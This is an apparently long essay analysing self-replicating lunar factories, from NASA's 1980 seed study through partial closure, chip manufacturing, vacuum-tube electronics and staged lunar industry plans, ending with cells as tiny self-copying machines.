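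To estimate throughput, the team assumed that a typical part weighs a tenth of a kilogram, compared with averages of about a kilogram for airplane parts and half a kilogram for car parts. A 100-ton seed would then have a million parts. A casting robot with a work area of one square meter could make molds for about 100 parts at a time. Making molds for all the parts in a year would take 10,000 rounds, or one every 52 minutes, which leaves about 30 seconds to shape each mold. Only a tenth of the parts would need further machining.

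The team considered this feasible, and it may be for brackets and housings. But the calculation is little help in judging the difficult parts, because it counts a precision valve the same as a washer and leaves electronics to a separate study. The team also arrived at its figure of a thousand different kinds of part by assuming that the seed would contain an average of a thousand pieces of each kind.

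The team chose a carbon dioxide laser because the Moon can supply the gases for it, whereas the crystals in many other lasers need rare elements. But such a laser also needs very accurate mirrors. One adviser pointed out that a laser could finish a rough mirror precisely enough for use in another laser, but nobody had designed the complete process. The team admitted that it could not yet satisfactorily answer the questions of parts and assembly closure.

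### Power and control

The team's case for energy closure depends on how much power the seed needs. Its nominal power is 1.7 megawatts, which a canopy 120 meters across could supply at about 150 watts per square meter. But estimates of the requirement range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, mostly because of uncertainty about the chemical plant. The team preferred the lower values because dissolving rock in acid takes less energy than melting it. At the highest estimate, the canopy would need almost seven times the area and, if its weight grew in proportion, would weigh about 150 tons, more than the whole seed was supposed to weigh.

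For information closure, the team estimated how much computer memory the factory would need. A full description of the seed came to 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, and running it would take about two gigabytes. That was a lot of data in 1980 but would now fit on a cheap memory card. The estimates were also very rough; for the acid plant, the team allowed the equivalent of a 200-page book for each of its 34 subsystems and half as much for each valve.

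Programming the robots was a harder problem than providing enough memory. The team expected mobile robots to diagnose and repair burst pipes, jammed equipment and even explosion damage, and nobody in 1980 could have programmed a robot to do that. The report allows for operators on Earth to run the factory instead, which would give up information closure but keep the rest of the design.

Freitas and Merkle later argued that computer viruses prove full information closure is possible, since viruses copy themselves without human direction. This is weak evidence for a factory, because a virus runs on computers that people build and maintain, and it doesn't have to repair any machinery. The example also doesn't show whether written designs and programs would contain all the knowledge a factory needs.

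### The development plan and why nobody funded it

The *Realization* part of the report sets out three stages for putting the idea into practice. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from large units such as circuit cards and sections of arm, copy its program onto a disk, insert the disk into the new robot and switch it on. The new robot would then have to build a third, a step the team called the Fertility Test. In the second stage, robots would assemble those units from smaller parts such as motors, bearings, gears and chips. In the third, they would build the machines that make the parts. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's plan continued until the system could work from only ore and soil.

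The team estimated that the first demonstration would take about five years and cost $5 million to $50 million in 1980 dollars, and that the complete program would take 20 years. The demonstration would have been a reasonable way to learn about robot assembly but would have revealed little about closure, which becomes a practical problem only in the third stage. The LEGO robot at Johns Hopkins later achieved something similar to the first stage, but factories elsewhere still made all of its parts.

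NASA funded none of it. Frosch left when the presidency changed hands in 1981, and the new leadership rejected the plan. Freitas and Merkle suspect that resistance within the agency contributed, although Freitas was not a neutral observer. Von Tiesenhausen submitted a proposal for further work on replication and closure, apparently without success. Charles Rosen failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to fund research on self-replicating robots.

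Self-replication also met practical objections. Friedman recalled that robotics managers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the University of Southern California told him it was too difficult, would take too long to develop, and was unnecessary for the scientific missions they were planning. The last objection was probably the hardest to answer, because a space probe does not need a factory. In June 1983 Frosch wrote to Freitas that he was still interested in self-replicating systems but knew of no one seriously working on them.

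## Imported parts and the problem of microchips

NASA's lunar team treated every part that its factory could not make as a gap to close, but an engineer can instead keep sending the part from Earth. **Partial closure** means that a system makes most of its own parts and imports the rest. A **vitamin part** is an imported part that the system needs but cannot make. The name comes from nutrition. Freitas and Merkle point out that people must get vitamin C from food to live and reproduce, while most other vertebrates make their own.

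The usual imported "vitamin" parts, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, are light and hard to make. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), a design for a spacecraft that copies itself, concludes that a probe could in theory make everything on board. In the design, the probe still carries its solar cells and general electronic components from Earth, because the machinery for making them would be too difficult to build.

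The physicist Gerard O'Neill, who promoted space colonies in the 1970s, thought full closure was not worth the money. In a 1990 article that Freitas and Merkle quote, he argued that a lunar factory should copy only its heavy, repetitive parts, because many of its complex components are light and therefore cheap to launch. Participants in workshops at his Space Studies Institute reached a similar conclusion about control. They expected people on Earth to run many of the machines by radio, and thought the repairman would be the hardest worker to replace.

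### What 96 percent closure saves

Early studies of space manufacturing estimated that 90 to 96 percent of a factory's mass could come from lunar material. George Friedman noted that supplying 96 percent locally would cut the mass shipped to the Moon by a factor of 25, since only 4 tons in every 100 would come from Earth. The factor is 1/(1 − c), where c is the share of mass supplied locally, so it is 10 at 90 percent and 100 at 99 percent.

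The estimates are weaker evidence than they may seem. According to Freitas and Merkle, they applied to manufacturing systems that did not replicate. They also cover only where the material comes from, not how hard it is to turn into parts.

Figures for growing industries are similar, though. In the first set of equipment that Metzger and colleagues would send to the Moon, electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the 7.7 tons, or 5 percent. In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020), the space engineer Alex Ellery estimates that vitamin parts make up about 10 percent of the inventory of NASA's 1980 factory, counting motors as well as electronics, bearings and instruments.

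### How imports grow

Suppose a 100-ton plant has 96 percent closure. Its first copy needs 4 tons of imports. After ten doublings there are 1,023 copies, which have needed 4 × 1,023 = 4,092 tons, half of it for the last doubling alone. In general, a plant of mass M needs total imports of

I = (1 − c) × M × (2ⁿ − 1)

over n doublings. For a 100-ton plant, this gives:

| Share of mass made locally | Imports for the first copy | Total after 10 doublings | Total after 20 doublings |
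|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 10,230 tons | 10.5 million tons |
| 96% | 4 tons | 4,092 tons | 4.2 million tons |
| 99% | 1 ton | 1,023 tons | 1 million tons |
| 99.9% | 100 kilograms | 102 tons | 105,000 tons |

After ten doublings at 96 percent closure, the Moon has 102,400 tons of plant, so importing 4,092 tons is still worthwhile. But imports keep growing with the plant, and better closure only delays that growth. Cutting the imported share to a tenth delays the point at which imports reach any given total by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doublings, which is about five years if a plant copies itself in 18 months.

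Eventually the supplier cannot keep up. If rockets deliver at most 100 tons of vitamin parts a year, and each copy needs 4 tons and takes 18 months, the deliveries can support 37 plants copying themselves at full speed. The industry passes that number during its sixth doubling. It then grows linearly, like Zykov's cube robots, by at most 25 plants a year. Replacing worn parts slows growth further. If the imported parts last ten years, each plant needs 0.4 tons of replacements a year, so 250 plants use up the whole delivery and growth stops.

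Partial closure therefore makes it easier to start but leaves growth dependent on the supplier. O'Neill could accept this dependence because he planned only seven doublings of a set of facilities weighing less than 50 tons. At 96 percent closure, those doublings would require at most 254 tons of imports.

Dependence on imports can also give people a way to stop replication. Ellery's design for a lunar plant relies on Earth for sodium and chlorine, which would arrive as salt. The plant recycles its salt, but each new copy needs its own supply, which people could withhold. This safeguard might not last. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that adding material from asteroids would permit full physical closure, meaning that replication would need no materials from Earth.

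### Why chips are usually last

Friedman suggested that the weight of the equipment needed to make a part, relative to the weight of the part, is a better guide to how hard the part is to make than its mass alone. Chips require many tons of equipment for a few ounces of product, so he put microelectronics at the top of "everyone's list" of vitamin parts.

Freitas and Merkle give the ratio as about 35,000, which is roughly the number of ounces in a metric ton and should be read as an order of magnitude. They also calculate that a machine making one chip a minute would produce its own mass in chips in 24 days. For a three-ton machine, each chip would have to weigh several ounces. At a more realistic one gram per chip, the same machine would take almost six years.

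An industry needs very few chips by weight, so the main difficulty is the size of the smallest useful chip factory. Suppose the factory's equipment weighs 10,000 tons and each 100-ton plant contains ten kilograms of chips. Sending chips then takes less mass than sending the factory until there are a million plants. Growing to that number from a single plant takes about 20 doublings, or 30 years at 18 months each. Throughout that time the industry would make 99.99 percent of its own mass, and making the remaining 0.01 percent would require a factory a hundred times as heavy as the original seed.

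The 10,000 tons is only an illustration, but leading chip factories are enormous. In March 2025 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, for six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research center. Such factories start with silicon that has at most about one foreign atom in a billion. They build circuits on it in layers, in about a thousand steps over around three months. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, which determines where later steps add, remove or alter material.

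The Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced lithography machines. In 2025 its newest model cost about $400 million and weighed about 150 tons, 50% more than NASA's entire seed. To produce light with a short enough wavelength, the machine fires a laser at some 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Glass lenses would absorb this light, so the German company Zeiss makes mirrors to focus it. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimeter. ASML has around 5,000 suppliers, which have suppliers of their own, and all of them depend on skilled workers. Adding enough machines to a lunar factory to close this gap would take a very long time.

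Chips need such purity and precision partly because they contain so many transistors. If each transistor is faulty with probability p, a chip with N transistors and no spares works with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ.

Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. If one transistor in a thousand were faulty, about 10 percent of chips that size would work. A chip with 100,000 transistors would practically never work, and modern processors have billions. Dust is one cause of faults, so Metzger and colleagues plan for their lunar industry to make 80 tons of construction equipment, for building dust-free laboratories, before it attempts lithography.

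### Stockpiles, older chips and smaller factories

Chips weigh so little that the simplest solution is to send a large stock at the start. At ten kilograms per plant, ten tons of chips would equip a thousand plants, enough for almost ten doublings. These could be the best chips available at launch, so they could run any control software that existed by then.

Each tenfold increase in the stockpile of chips allows only 3.3 more doublings of the industry, and chips eventually fail. The computers on the Voyager spacecraft have run for more than four decades, but their circuits are much coarser than modern ones, which tend to wear out sooner. A stockpile mainly gives an industry time to build its own chip factory.

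That factory could make older designs with larger features. Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar chips to have fewer transistors in a given area than chips from Earth, but to be good enough for equipment designed around them. According to Ellery's *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources for In-Situ Artificial Intelligence Applications*, the 8051, a simple controller chip introduced in 1980, has 2,200 logic gates, while a modern computer has about 500 million.

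An 8051 microcontroller can run a pump or hold a furnace at a set temperature. But it carries out roughly a million simple instructions a second, so a robot whose vision software needs a trillion operations a second would require at least a million 8051s. Chips from around 2000 would be a better compromise because they can run a full operating system, but the factories that made them were already large and needed very pure materials.

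Another approach is to make the chip factory smaller. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made chips with 100 transistors each in his parents' garage, using secondhand equipment and commercial silicon wafers. A hundred transistors are enough for an amplifier or a few dozen logic gates, but not for a computer that could run a factory.

A better-equipped workshop could draw much finer circuits with a beam of electrons, without an ASML machine. The beam draws a pattern bit by bit, so a single layer on one wafer can take hours or days, while ASML's machines process more than a hundred wafers an hour. Such slow production would ruin a commercial chipmaker, but an industry that needs only a few kilograms of chips might be able to accept it. This seems the most plausible way for a modest kit to make processors that can run demanding software. The workshop would still need pure silicon, special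 gases and clean rooms, so this method would reduce the equipment needed much more than the range of supplies.

### Motors from lunar materials

Ellery wants to do without chips. He argues that rovers, milling machines, 3D printers and robot arms are all arrangements of electric motors and the electronics that control them. A plant that could make both the motors and the electronics from local materials would no longer have to import its most important vitamin parts. He hopes to build such a plant with a mass of about ten tons, a tenth of the mass of NASA's seed.

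The motors are closer to working than the electronics. By 2020 Ellery's laboratory had printed motor cores from plastic filled with iron particles. Its printed coils, made of copper-filled plastic, melted at the currents a motor needs, so the laboratory etched coils from copper foil instead. It had not yet finished a fully printed motor.

These prototypes also had copper coils, and some had neodymium magnets, both of which a lunar plant would have to replace. In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, Ellery proposes replacing the magnets with silicon-steel electromagnets and the copper with wire made of nickel or an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. In *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon*, Ellery (2025) reported a laboratory process that covers every step from simulated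 lunar soil to aluminum wire for 3D printing, but does not yet extend to making a motor.

### Computers made of vacuum tubes

Ellery considers it impossible to make chips from lunar resources because chip factories are extremely expensive and need high temperatures, tightly controlled conditions and chemicals that the Moon lacks. Ellery (2022) adds in *Neural Computational Architectures from In-Situ Resources for Planetary Exploration* that silicon is plentiful there but dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its useful electrical properties, are not. The point about dopants is weak because Ellery's table shows that some lunar rock is 0.6 percent phosphorus, a common dopant, and chips need so little that Earth could send many years' supply in a small container. The other reasons are stronger, but Metzger and colleagues disagree with the conclusion and expect robots to build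 lithography machines on the Moon.

Ellery's alternative is the vacuum tube, which computers used before transistors. A hot tungsten filament releases electrons, which cross a vacuum to a nickel plate. A small voltage on a nickel grid between them controls the flow, so the tube can work as an amplifier or a switch. Apart from the tungsten and nickel, it needs little more than glass or ceramic, wire and a coating for the filament. Average lunar soil contains so little tungsten that getting one kilogram would mean processing about 2,700 tons of soil. Ellery therefore relies on finding the remains of metallic meteorites.

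A computer built from vacuum tubes would be very bulky. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had almost 17,500 tubes, weighed more than 25 tons and used 150 kilowatts. A logic gate takes one or two tubes, so a tube version of the 8051 would need up to 4,400. In proportion to ENIAC, it would weigh about six tons and use 38 kilowatts. A modern computer built from a billion tubes would weigh 1.4 million tons and use more than eight gigawatts. ENIAC lost a tube about every two days, and at the same failure rate per tube, the billion-tube machine would lose one every three seconds.

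Memory would be bulky too. Ellery proposes magnetic cores, tiny rings that each hold one bit. If each ring weighed a tenth of a milligram, the rings needed to store the 272-billion-bit description of NASA's factory would weigh 27 tons without their wiring. A machine that threaded a thousand rings a second would take more than eight years to thread them all.

Ellery agrees that ordinary computers built from tubes would be impractical, and suggests analog neural networks instead. In these circuits, each artificial neuron adds up several input voltages, giving each a different weight, and its output depends on the total. Resistors can set the weights, so the circuit does the arithmetic without fetching instructions from memory.

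Ellery argues that such neural networks grow far more slowly than digital circuits as tasks become harder, but the theorem he cites does not establish this. It shows that a neural network can do the same job as a logic circuit with fewer layers, but the theorem's upper bound on the network's total number of elements is slightly higher than the number in the circuit.

The experiments so far have been small. Ellery's group simulated a tube-based network with two inputs, three neurons in the middle and one output. Each section of the circuit worked separately, but the complete network failed to learn, possibly because of the tube circuits that were supposed to adjust the weights.

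The group then built a different network with two inputs, two middle neurons and two outputs, and mounted it on a small rover with two obstacle sensors. After training, the rover steered around obstacles. But the network's amplifiers used transistors, someone adjusted the weights by hand, and an Arduino, a small computer board, controlled the wheel motors. The experiment shows that a very simple analog network can steer a rover, but not that a lunar plant could make such a network.

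A larger network could do more. Ellery takes the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, as a possible minimum for adaptive behavior. One of his neuron designs uses four amplifiers, and a typical 1950s tube amplifier needed two tubes. A 302-neuron network would therefore take about 2,400 tubes, a seventh as many as ENIAC had. A network that size is feasible for a machine that doesn't have to move much.

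GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Building it with one resistor per weight, at a tenth of a gram each, would take 17,500 tons of resistors alone. Networks built from fixed resistors also cannot learn, so Ellery would train them beforehand, which would require something more powerful than the networks.

Sensors made on the Moon would limit the robots as well. *Bio-Inspired Strategies Are Adaptable to Sensors Manufactured on the Moon* (2024) proposes cameras built from light-detecting tubes. The tubes are too bulky for a detailed image, so the robot would have to compensate by moving its camera in small steps. Tube electronics could probably handle obstacle avoidance and steady chemical processes, but not run software that plans production or diagnoses an unfamiliar breakdown.

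A mixed system looks more practical. The plant could make its own motors and simple vacuum-tube controllers. It might also make its own circuit boards, since Electronic Specifier's *Moon dust electronics* describes a project to produce conductive ink from the metal left over when oxygen is extracted from lunar soil. Imported chips would go only into a central computer, which would plan the work and direct the robots by radio. The robots might not need any chips, since television cameras and radio links ran on tubes in the 1950s. If this reduced the chips in each plant from ten kilograms to one, a ten-ton stockpile would equip 10,000 plants instead of 1,000. Each plant would still lose its planning software when its last processor failed.

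## Building up in stages from a kit that cannot copy itself

The seed that NASA's team designed in 1980 had to be able to build another seed as soon as it had unpacked itself, which restricts nearly every design choice. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, which favors a closed lunar plant of this kind, argues that closure calls for common minerals and simple parts. It proposes basing even the power supply, a nuclear fission plant, on lunar resources.

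A kit that grows in stages can start with much less. At first it might make only rough castings, as long as they are good enough to build a machine shop that can build something better. At each stage, the existing machines and whatever arrives from Earth must be enough to make a more capable set.

Metzger and colleagues base their lunar industry on this idea. According to Freitas and Merkle's history, O'Neill and his Space Studies Institute were looking for a small package of equipment that could expand its own abilities over the years in the late 1970s, although Metzger and colleagues believed nobody had discussed the idea before. Their main addition was a calculation of how such an industry would develop from one generation of machines to the next.

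### Six generations of lunar machines

The starting set weighs 7.7 tons. It contains five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots for assembly and repair, and a two-ton power station. The set uses 64 kilowatts and makes four kilograms of parts an hour.

The plan is for these machines to build a set with roughly 1700s technology, and for later sets to advance to present-day technology. The relative weight in the table is a machine's weight compared with that of an equivalent machine from Earth, which Metzger and colleagues call the "crudeness factor".

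| Generation | Relative weight | Materials it can make | Electronics | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Complete machines come from Earth | Remote, or from a human outpost |
| 2.0 | 2.5 | The same | Electronics boxes come from Earth | Remote |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | Plastics, rubbers, some chemicals | Crude components made locally | Remote |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | More chemicals, simple fabrics | 90% local, chips from Earth | Remote, with trials of autonomy |
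| 4.0 | 1 | Layered and other advanced materials | 95% local, first lithography machines | Closely supervised autonomy |
| 5.0 | 1 | The same, on a large scale | 99% local, including chips | Loosely supervised autonomy |
| 6.0 | 1 | Everything it needs | 100% local | Nearly full autonomy |

The second generation is cruder than the first because the first comes from factories on Earth. The lunar refinery is too small to separate metals properly, so it produces what the plan calls "mongrel alloys". Parts made from these are weak and have to be thicker, although the Moon's low gravity helps a little. The extra weight adds printing time but no launch cost, and in return the industry gets machines with a larger total output.

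Robot production moves to the Moon in a similar way. The first two generations make no robots, so Earth sends complete ones. From the third generation on, the Moon makes their frames, and Earth sends cameras, computers, motors and sensors until the Moon can make those too. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) similarly describes off-Earth industry's dependence on Earth as "neither binary nor permanent".

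People on Earth control the early robots remotely (teleoperation). A radio signal takes about 2.5 seconds to reach the Moon and return, which makes tasks like tightening a screw difficult. The operator therefore works in a simulation of the site that responds immediately, and the robot copies what happens in the simulation.

Teleoperation becomes expensive as the industry grows. A robot that works 70 percent of the time needs about three operators on 40-hour weeks, so 60 robots need fewer than 200 people, but 100,000 robots need about 300,000. The signal delay also becomes unmanageable beyond the Moon. Metzger and colleagues took their schedule for autonomy from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to be as capable as a lizard by 2020, a mouse by 2030, a monkey by 2040 and a human by 2050. The lunar industry needs only mouse-level robots, which learn from success and failure.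 Moravec's scale is a poor guide to when robots will be good enough at assembly, because it puts abstract reasoning last and AI has not developed in that order.

### What the model predicts

In the cheaper of the two main cases, rockets land 12 tons on the Moon over about 20 years. The industry ends with 156 tons of equipment and 60 humanoid robots, and needs nothing more from Earth. In the other case, the machines work at full speed, and Earth must send 41 tons because a faster-growing industry needs more imported robots and electronics. That industry ends with up to 40,000 tons of equipment and 100,000 robots.

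The machines in the cheaper case work at half speed on average, which is the slowest rate at which Metzger and colleagues found that the industry survives. Halving the rate makes the final industry about 256 times smaller. Compounding explains much of this, since halving the output of six successive generations would divide the total by 2⁶ = 64. The rest probably comes from fixed needs, such as the 80 tons of construction equipment for clean laboratories, which take a larger share of a smaller output.

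For most of its growth, the slower industry stays at around 100 tons. Metzger and colleagues note that this matches the mass of NASA's 1980 seed and take the match as support for the figure. The match is weak evidence because NASA's team had chosen 100 tons in advance.

They also extrapolate that if the industry's energy use kept tripling every year, it would pass that of the United States 11 years after the fifth generation. This is more an illustration of exponential growth than a forecast for a lunar industry.

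### What the results depend on

On certain peaks near the lunar poles, solar panels could power the industry 70 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent nearer the equator. Building nearer the equator would cut working time by less than half, but it would cut growth by more than a factor of ten because growth compounds.

Printing speed matters even more. The main cases assume that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, while the commercial printers that Metzger and colleagues surveyed managed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) repeats the calculation with the same equipment printing at 0.1 kilograms an hour. Annual output falls from 24.5 tons to 4.9 tons. The energy needed per kilogram of parts rises from 16 to 80 kilowatt-hours, because the rest of the equipment uses as much power as before. A crude copy of the starting set would weigh about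 19 tons, so making one would take four years instead of nine months.

Adding printers helps only up to a point, since the industry has to reproduce the printers too. However many there are, a generation can't copy itself faster than a printer can print its own mass. Metzger and colleagues put this limit at three months for a 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour and runs 70 percent of the time. Their arithmetic seems to be wrong, because

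300 / (0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 4,290 hours,

or about six months. With crude alloys that make the copy 2.5 times as heavy, the limit is nearly 15 months, not the 7.5 they give. Slow printers are therefore a bigger problem than they thought.

They suggest using the printers to make molds and then casting most parts, which they expect would raise the rate to a kilogram an hour. Shubov (2021) estimates in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* that most industrial machines make their own mass in products within a few days. A 300-kilogram printer needs 25 days to do the same, even at half a kilogram an hour. Large printers that melt metal wire are faster, but they leave rough surfaces that need machining.

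The speed of the robots mainly affects how much has to be launched from Earth. In the model, a robot takes four weeks to assemble an average machine in the first generation and eight weeks in the last, when the machines are more complicated. If robots are three times as fast, the total launched falls to about 12 tons. If they are three times as slow, it rises to 83 tons, because the early generations need more robots from Earth. Without those extra robots, the whole process would take six to eight years longer.

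### What the model leaves out

Metzger and colleagues call their assessment "very rough" and say they made it mainly to organize their thinking and start a discussion. They leave out the cost of developing the technology and paying the operators. They don't model solar cell failures directly, but assume a large surplus will cover them. Some of their simplifications make the plan look harder than it might be. For example, they assume most machines are retired after one generation, and they leave out the savings from building larger chemical plants.

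The most serious omission is that the model measures output only by mass. The next generation is complete once the printers have made enough kilograms, even if nobody knows how to print a good valve. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* adds a separate condition for each class of component, so that extra steel can't make up for missing motors or electronics. It predicts that robots will install solar arrays and tanks on the Moon long before they can make the working parts inside such equipment.

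Metzger and colleagues also assume that machines improve from one generation to the next. They chose a crudeness factor that falls from 2.5 to 1.5 and then to 1, and they did not model how crude machines would make better ones.

*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) does not rely on such improvement. Its seed contains a base station, four robots and several thousand modern circuit boards. The robots build more robots around the boards and make everything else with 18th- and 19th-century technology. In the paper's simulation, 3,000 robots and 23,500 other pieces of equipment turn an asteroid into the frame of a space station in 12 years. The robots cannot make circuit boards, so the initial supply limits how many robots they can build.

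### How tools can make more accurate tools

The history of machine tools is the best evidence that crude machines can make better ones, rather than copying their own errors and adding more with each generation.

A screw-cutting lathe turns a metal rod while a long screw, the lead screw, moves a cutting tool along it. Gears link the rod to the lead screw, so the tool advances a fixed distance per turn and cuts a thread. The English engineer Henry Maudslay built an influential all-metal version around 1800. If a thread on the lead screw is slightly out of place, the tool moves too far or not far enough, and the new screw has the same fault.

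A long nut reduces such errors. It touches many threads at once and follows their average position. If the errors of the threads are independent and have a typical size s, a nut that touches n threads has a typical error of

s / √n.

Averaging over 16 threads cuts the error to a quarter. The machinist can then install the new screw as the lead screw and repeat the process. If every thread is too wide by the same amount, averaging doesn't help, but the machinist can compare the screw with a standard length and add a mechanism that corrects the error by turning the nut slightly as it travels.

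Making a flat surface is harder, because it seems to require another flat surface to check against. In 1840 the engineer Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, publicized a solution that needs only three rough metal plates. A worker coats one plate thinly with dye and rubs it against another. The dye marks the high spots, and the worker scrapes them away by hand until the plates touch everywhere.

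Two plates aren't enough, because one could be slightly domed and the other slightly hollow, and they would still fit. With three plates, the worker makes every pair fit. Let a, b and c be the heights of the three plates above a perfect plane at points that meet. Two plates fit if a bump on one meets an equal hollow on the other, so

a + b = 0

b + c = 0

a + c = 0.

The first two equations give a = c, and the third then gives 2a = 0. All three plates must be flat. (A twisted shape can survive if the plates always meet in the same orientation, so the worker also gives them quarter turns.)

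The final accuracy of this process depends on the smallest error the worker can detect and the smallest amount of metal the worker can remove. A film of dye can reveal errors of a few thousandths of a millimeter. None of the tools is itself accurate, and the scraper is just a hand-held piece of hard steel. Similarly, the simulated robot arm that Kabamba and colleagues studied could keep reproducing only when it sensed and corrected its errors.

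Hardness poses a similar problem, because a cutting tool has to be harder than the metal it cuts. Toolmakers shape steel while it is soft and then harden it with heat, so a hardened steel tool can cut another tool from the same steel.

Once a workshop has flat plates and good screws, it can make straight guides for lathes, and those lathes can make better screws. Charles Rosen wanted robots to develop as the early lathes had, but Freitas and Merkle report that he knew of nobody who had worked out such a system.

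### The Gingery workshop

In the early 1980s, the American hobbyist David Gingery published a series of books on building a metalworking shop from scrap. The first explains how to make a small foundry from a metal bucket lined with heat-resistant clay. A charcoal fire with a blower gets hot enough to melt scrap aluminum, which the builder pours into molds made by packing damp sand around wooden patterns.

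In the second book, the builder makes a lathe from the castings, scraping the sliding surfaces flat by hand and using the half-finished lathe to machine some of its remaining parts. In later books, the builder uses the foundry and lathe to make a shaper, which cuts flat surfaces, and then a milling machine and a drill press. Hobbyists have built working machines from these instructions, so it is possible to build a basic machine shop starting from a furnace and hand tools.

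But the shop still depends on outside industry. Its builder buys electric motors, steel bars, bolts and threaded rod, and uses an electric drill, files and other tools from a hardware store. The aluminum comes from scrap, so someone else has already done the hard work of refining it, whereas a lunar kit would have to refine its own.

Maudslay's workshop had similar advantages. Britain already had ironworks, coal mines and skilled clockmakers, and customers paid for each improvement, so no one had to finance the whole process in advance. Each stage was also useful in Shubov's much older example, where bronze pickaxes dug ore faster than horn picks and bronze hatchets cut more of the wood needed for smelting. An early lunar industry, by contrast, would have few customers, and people on Earth might have to support it for 20 years.

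The historical cases therefore support the claim that accuracy can improve with each generation of tools. They don't show that 7.7 tons of equipment can do this without people on site, and nobody has tried a project like Gingery's with robots and raw ore.

### Industries are networks

A common objection to all such plans is that real industries are networks of specialists, not kits. Metzger and colleagues agree and expect lunar industry to develop specialized sites, with a single laboratory making chips for all the other sites.

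Their model leaves all of this out and treats the industry as a number of similar sets of machines, with no transport between sites. This is reasonable for the first few tons but less so as the products get more complicated, because a specialized machine is worth building only if there is enough work for it.

The slower of the two main cases ends with 156 tons of equipment that can supposedly make everything it needs, including chips. ASML's newest lithography machine alone weighs about that much. Simpler lunar chips would allow much smaller machines, but a chip factory would still need many of them. The case that ends with 40,000 tons has far more room for specialized machines, so full closure is more believable there, even though it needs more than three times as much mass from Earth.

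Shubov avoids part of the difficulty by keeping the link to Earth. His "guided" factory makes simple machines and most parts locally, imports its most complicated equipment, and relies on human operators, whose number grows with the factory. He thinks a fully self-replicating factory might need technologies centuries away.

### Lunar manufacturing plans in 2025 and 2026

Most current plans for the Moon would use local materials without making the industry self-expanding. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes lunar factories that would build satellites for AI computing. Most of each satellite's mass would come from the Moon, while chips and other light parts would come from Earth. An electromagnetic launcher would throw the satellites into space. Like Ford's River Rouge plant, these factories would make nearly all of a product, but the plan does not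 describe them making more factories. SpaceX also warns investors that its lunar plans involve technologies that are unproven or do not yet exist.

Jaret Matthews, who runs the lunar rover company Astrolab, expects robotic factories to arrive on the Moon in pieces from Earth (Gerut 2026, *‘Pure insanity’*). The economic case for them doesn't depend on replication. Patrick Suermann, a construction researcher, told Kovac that the factories would probably make sense because launching from the Moon takes less fuel (*Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*).

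Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, has also announced a "self-growing city" on the Moon in less than ten years. The phrase implies self-expansion but doesn't describe a design for it. Rabie (2026), in *Musk Wants a Self-Growing Moon City in 10 Years*, reports a study that found that a city of more than a million people would use up the Moon's estimated 600 million tons of ice in a little over two years. Robots don't need drinking water, but Metzger and colleagues' industry would use the same ice to make plastics, rubber and rocket fuel. This is partly why they want to move most of the industry to the asteroids.

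NASA's goal is a base where astronauts can live. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon*, reports that in November 2026 the agency chose eight companies to compete for up to $10 billion of lunar deliveries. In its *Moon Base User's Guide* (2026), NASA plans to land about 4, 60 and 150 tons of cargo in three phases. The plan includes processing local resources and preparing sites with lunar soil, but it has no goal of using machines to build other machines.

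These plans also weaken one reason for starting with a tiny kit. Metzger and colleagues assumed a launch cost of $10,000 per kilogram and four tons in Earth orbit for every ton landed on the Moon. On those figures, launching a 100-ton kit would cost $4 billion and a 12-ton kit about $500 million. SpaceX designed the current version of its Starship rocket to carry 100 tons to orbit, so at the same ratio four flights could deliver the larger kit. If Starship becomes as cheap as SpaceX hopes, it may be better to send a heavier kit and skip the crudest generations.

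The robots and power supply would then be the harder part. In its first phase, NASA wants to show that machines on the Moon can handle ten-kilogram loads, connect cables by remote control and generate five kilowatts. Metzger and colleagues' starting set needs 64 kilowatts, and its three robots have to assemble chemical plants.

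## Cells and molecular machines as very small starting kits

Metzger and colleagues' starting set for the Moon weighs 7.7 tons, and NASA's 1980 seed weighs about 100 tons. A bacterium weighs around a trillionth of a gram, yet some kinds can copy themselves in under an hour from sugar, water and a few dissolved salts. Cells are the strongest evidence that a starting kit could be tiny. They have also inspired proposals for artificial machines of similar size that would make both industrial products and copies of themselves.

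### What a bacterium contains

A billion cells of *Escherichia coli*, the best-studied bacterium, have a dry mass of 374 micrograms, according to *Generation of Bacterial Diversity by Segregation of DNA Strands*, or about 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ grams each. More than half of that is protein. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* gives the genome as about 4.5 million base pairs with about 4,000 genes, and the number of protein molecules per cell as between a hundred thousand and a few million. Most genes code for one kind of protein, so the cell has thousands of kinds of parts, compared with two in Penrose's blocks.

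Each base pair carries two bits, so the whole genome holds 9 million bits, or about a megabyte. NASA's team estimated that a full description of its lunar seed would take 30,000 times as much. DNA makes up only about 2.5 percent of the cell's dry mass, whereas the instruction tape takes up most of every working version of von Neumann's design.

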